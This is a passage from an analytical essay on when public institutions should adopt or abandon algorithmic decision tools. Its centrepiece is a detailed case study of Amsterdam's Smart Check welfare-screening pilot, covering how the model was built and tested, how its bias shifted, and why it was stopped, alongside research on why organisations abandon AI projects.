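If the school system drops the tool, teachers will go on choosing which children to refer, and they may overlook the quiet ones. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 pupils need help, and that teachers who refer 100 pupils find 30 of those 150, while the tool would find 42. Rejecting the tool because it misses 108 children would then mean keeping a process that misses 120.

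This is a strong reply to any ground that faults an algorithm for something people also do. Teachers can mistake an accent for a difficulty, call workers have no infallible source of answers either, and a judge's private impression of a defendant may be harder to contest than a printed score. The reply is much weaker against harms that the algorithm would add. A teacher who misjudges accents affects one class, and a parent can talk to that teacher, but a model with the same fault repeats the mistake in every school that uses it and may leave a score on each child's file.

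There are also usually alternatives to the algorithm besides doing nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest simpler models, published priority categories, and making the help less scarce. For things like research grants, they also suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt this would suit bail. The school system could give every child a short reading test, which might remove the need to predict from their speech who needs one.

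Wang and colleagues concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, has the same flaws or causes other serious harm. This concession is larger than it looks, because supporters of a system almost always say that there is no alternative. The institution that wants the algorithm should normally have to compare it with the alternatives, since it has the records and budget that a pupil's parents lack.

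A popular compromise is to keep the algorithm and leave the final decision to a person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, gives this some support, reporting no sign that arbitrary choices between models systematically determined individual applicants' outcomes. But it warns against treating the result as a general endorsement of human oversight, because institutions have repeatedly used oversight to justify systems without fixing their underlying problems. A teacher who can overrule a score may well protect the girl with the accent, but the boy whom the tool passed is at greater risk because his score gives the teacher no reason to look again.

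## How projects are stopped in practice

Institutions sometimes drop an algorithm for reasons other than those that would justify dropping it. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications and abandoned it in 2023. It is a good case to study because the city let journalists examine the model and its test results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

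### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. This may delay the applicant's money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, says that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

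Officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. They projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since people who receive too much have to pay it back. It was reasonable to try the model because the existing process already subjected many innocent people to investigation.

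The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application using 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see which inputs produced a score. The model made no decisions about benefits. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check, describes a procedure in which one employee checks each flag, a second investigates and a third decides on the application.

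The label for applications was "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted staff could interpret subjectively. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### What the recipients' representatives objected to

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. City staff presented their plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised them to stop.

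openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists the council's objections. It considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

At that rate, 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A tool that caught 24 of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 970 would flag 97 honest people, or about four for every fraudster it caught. This example somewhat overstates the problem for Smart Check, which looked for errors of any kind, and these are presumably more common than fraud.

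The developers removed age and several other inputs and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council's objection about proportionality was an ordinary argument about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and the developers couldn't answer it by removing inputs.

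### The bias in testing and the correction

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

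The city also examined its caseworkers' errors, which institutions rarely do before they introduce a model. These errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

Whether the model was biased, and against whom, depended partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
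| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, much as in the dispute over COMPAS. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear that burden equally.

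To do this, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose that 60 out of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had merited investigation. If each of those 60 has a weight of 0.75 and each of the other 40 has a weight of 1.125, each set has a total weight of 45, so the model learns from data in which half of the non-Western applicants merited investigation. The developers made the opposite adjustment for Western applicants.

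On the old applications, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city's internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still treat migrant women unfairly.

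### The live pilot

The city tried Smart Check on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch article on legal protection against risk profiling, cites the city's final evaluation, in which the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Caseworkers had flagged 7%, although the two figures may not refer to exactly the same step. The application form disclosed the algorithm and let people opt out, but nobody did. This is weak evidence that they accepted it, since someone who needs money for rent may worry about how opting out will look.

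The bias now ran in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The journalists also found a bias against people with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because the threshold was too low, which is unsurprising given that half the cases in its training data merited investigation. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

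Some of the change could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 119 men and 145 women. A gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The city's own bias analysis was inconclusive. The gap by nationality may be firmer evidence, since Lighthouse Reports describes it as substantial. Either way, the city could no longer rely on the correction that had worked well on old applications.

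The accounts also disagree about how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the chance that one was warranted barely changed. The city concluded in its evaluation that the model selected applications more effectively than the old process and produced fewer false alarms. Neither conclusion is secure, because although staff checked the applications that the model flagged, Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

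In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed with the decision in April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract.

### Whether the model, the task or the process failed

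De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. They had some good arguments, since the threshold was easy to change and 1,582 applications are not many for measuring bias in several groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping meant going back to a process with its own biases, a problem the city's announcement did not resolve. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

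Officially, the city stopped the project because it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that had approved the project, objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. The objection is right, especially since nobody held the caseworkers to the same standard.

Earlier that month, De Zwart had given the city a better reason to stop. He argued that the city had not shown enough need for the algorithm, or enough benefit from it, to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The pilot supports his argument, because there was no clear gain in accuracy to offset the possible bias. Stopping was therefore reasonable, even though the official reason was poor.

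The results are stronger evidence against this version of the model than against the idea of screening applications, but any successor would probably have had some of the same problems. A new model trained on the same investigations would still have learned from staff members' subjective judgements about who was worth investigating. The Participation Council's main objection, that the city should not profile everyone who applies for help in order to find a few irregularities, would apply even to a model that treated every group alike. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. With that tool, a false alarm might mean an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

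Amsterdam's testing was much better than usual. The city first checked the model on old applications, compared it with the caseworkers, gave outsiders access, and stopped the project within months of the first live results. In Michigan, by contrast, a state system falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Amsterdam would have done even better if it had decided before the pilot how much bias, or how little improvement, would end the project.

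### Who can say no

The Participation Council could only advise. In January 2024 the city abolished it, citing an evaluation that found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, after staff had worked on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking for its vote. The alderman had the power to stop the project, and he did so 20 months after the recipients' representatives had asked.

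*Studying Up Public Sector AI*, by Kawakami and colleagues, found a similar distribution of power in the United States, using interviews and design exercises to study how public agencies decide whether to create or adopt AI tools. According to the summary by Chappidi and Singh (2026) in *To Build or Not to Build?*, pressure from outside organisations strongly influenced the agencies' decisions, and the research found a disconnect between the concerns of frontline workers and those of employees with more power. A caseworker may therefore be the first to notice that a tool doesn't fit the work but have little say in whether the agency keeps it.

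Decision-makers may also misjudge what benefit recipients want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human administrator and getting a faster decision from an AI system that was more likely to wrongly reject claims. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the increase in risk was 5 to 30%.

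The public as a whole tolerated a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed, but people who claimed benefits were less willing to accept an AI system. People who didn't claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. In the UK, the researchers told some participants that they could appeal to a human administrator, which raised trust only slightly. Many UK participants said they would prefer a human even if the AI system were as fast and accurate, so their reluctance wasn't only about errors.

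An ordinary opinion poll can hide the difference in support between benefit recipients and other people. About 20% of the American sample received benefits. If 40% of recipients and 60% of everyone else supported a tool, a poll of the whole sample would show 56% in favour, although most of the people the tool would affect opposed it.

The choices were hypothetical, and people about to miss a rent payment might value speed more than they expect to. The study also didn't test officials. Still, it gives some reason to doubt a project manager's impression that recipients object out of emotion. They may have a better idea of what a wrongful rejection does to people. This isn't enough reason to give recipients' representatives a veto over every tool, since a tool might also protect applicants from biased caseworkers. But a city that asks for their advice should at least have to answer their main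 objection before going ahead.

### Campaigns against harmful algorithms

Outsiders often have to force the decision. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that people had campaigned against because of actual or potential harm, 24 of which had been abandoned by the time of writing. Abandonment means that an organisation decides to stop building or using a system. The researchers built a timeline for each case from news articles, court documents and other public sources, and they identified six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

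| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone notices a problem and begins to criticise the system |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather more evidence about it |
| Dissemination | They make the evidence public |
| Dialogue | Critics and the system's owner argue about what to do |
| Decision | The owner, a court or another authority decides |
| Death | The system goes out of use |

In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to human assessments. Nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. State officials resisted the campaign that followed, and the algorithm was dropped about three years later, after a state court invalidated it. In other cases, the system's owner gave in within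 hours of the problem being discovered.

Johnson and colleagues chose cases that covered different fields and had plenty of documentation, so the figure of 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. They could not have included a campaign that nobody reported. They also suspect that some owners had reasons they never made public, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts.

Amsterdam fits this pattern only partly. The Participation Council criticised Smart Check before it had affected any applicants, and the city's own staff discovered the bias. An account that starts with public criticism of a harmful system will miss many projects that organisations stop internally.

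### Reasons that have little to do with ethics

Chappidi and Singh looked for those projects too. They also counted non-development, an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system at all. From a review of research, journalism and industry reports, they sorted the reasons into six categories:

- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance
- feedback from stakeholders, including protests by users or employees
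- difficulties in development, such as missing data or poor performance
- organisational dynamics, such as a change of priorities or a lack of support from leaders
- limited resources, including money, expertise and computing power
- legal and regulatory concerns

Chappidi and Singh then collected cases from a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. The database had 2,109 entries in October 2025, and 91 of these involved an abandoned AI system. The 28 survey respondents who qualified described 12 abandoned projects and another five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but hadn't. The table leaves out those five. Where it shows a range, Chappidi and Singh give two slightly different counts.

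| Reason that contributed | 91 public incidents | 12 abandoned projects in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Difficulties in development | 23–26 | 11 |
| Limited resources | 4 | 6 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3–10 | 8 |

The two columns differ so much mainly because the sources record different things. People add a case to an incident database when a system has caused harm or controversy, and 77 of the 91 systems had already been deployed. Most of the projects in the survey ended earlier, when few people outside the organisation could have objected to them. Twelve projects from volunteers recruited through professional networks are far too few to estimate how common each reason is, but they are enough to show that public incidents give a misleading picture of why projects end.

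The categories also overlap. All three survey projects with ethical concerns had development difficulties too. One was meant to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuses, but the team struggled to find reliable records of which vessels were offenders. The lack of reliable records was a technical problem, but a model trained on poor records could also have accused innocent crews. Smart Check would fall into at least three categories, because of its possible bias, its uncertain performance and the Participation Council's objections.

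The reason an organisation gives for stopping a project may not be the one that mattered most. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said could spread misinformation, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh conclude that cost may be a useful argument against systems that also have ethical problems. This seems sensible as a tactic, but an organisation that drops a harmful tool only because it is expensive may well start using it again when the price falls.

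Few of the practitioners said their organisation had a formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Some found serious problems early and continued anyway. For example, two projects lacked reliable labels from the start, but their teams abandoned them only after they began training models. In one of the five projects that went ahead, a practitioner warned that a language model might invent details when extracting information from leases, but the client wanted an AI product.

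Even a decision to stop may not last. Chappidi and Singh excluded many incidents from their count because the system had come back or only moved. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several practitioners in the survey expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project once they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations write down what would have to change before they try again. For Smart Check, more staff time would not be enough, and the list might include better labels, a fair comparison with caseworkers and an answer to the Participation Council.
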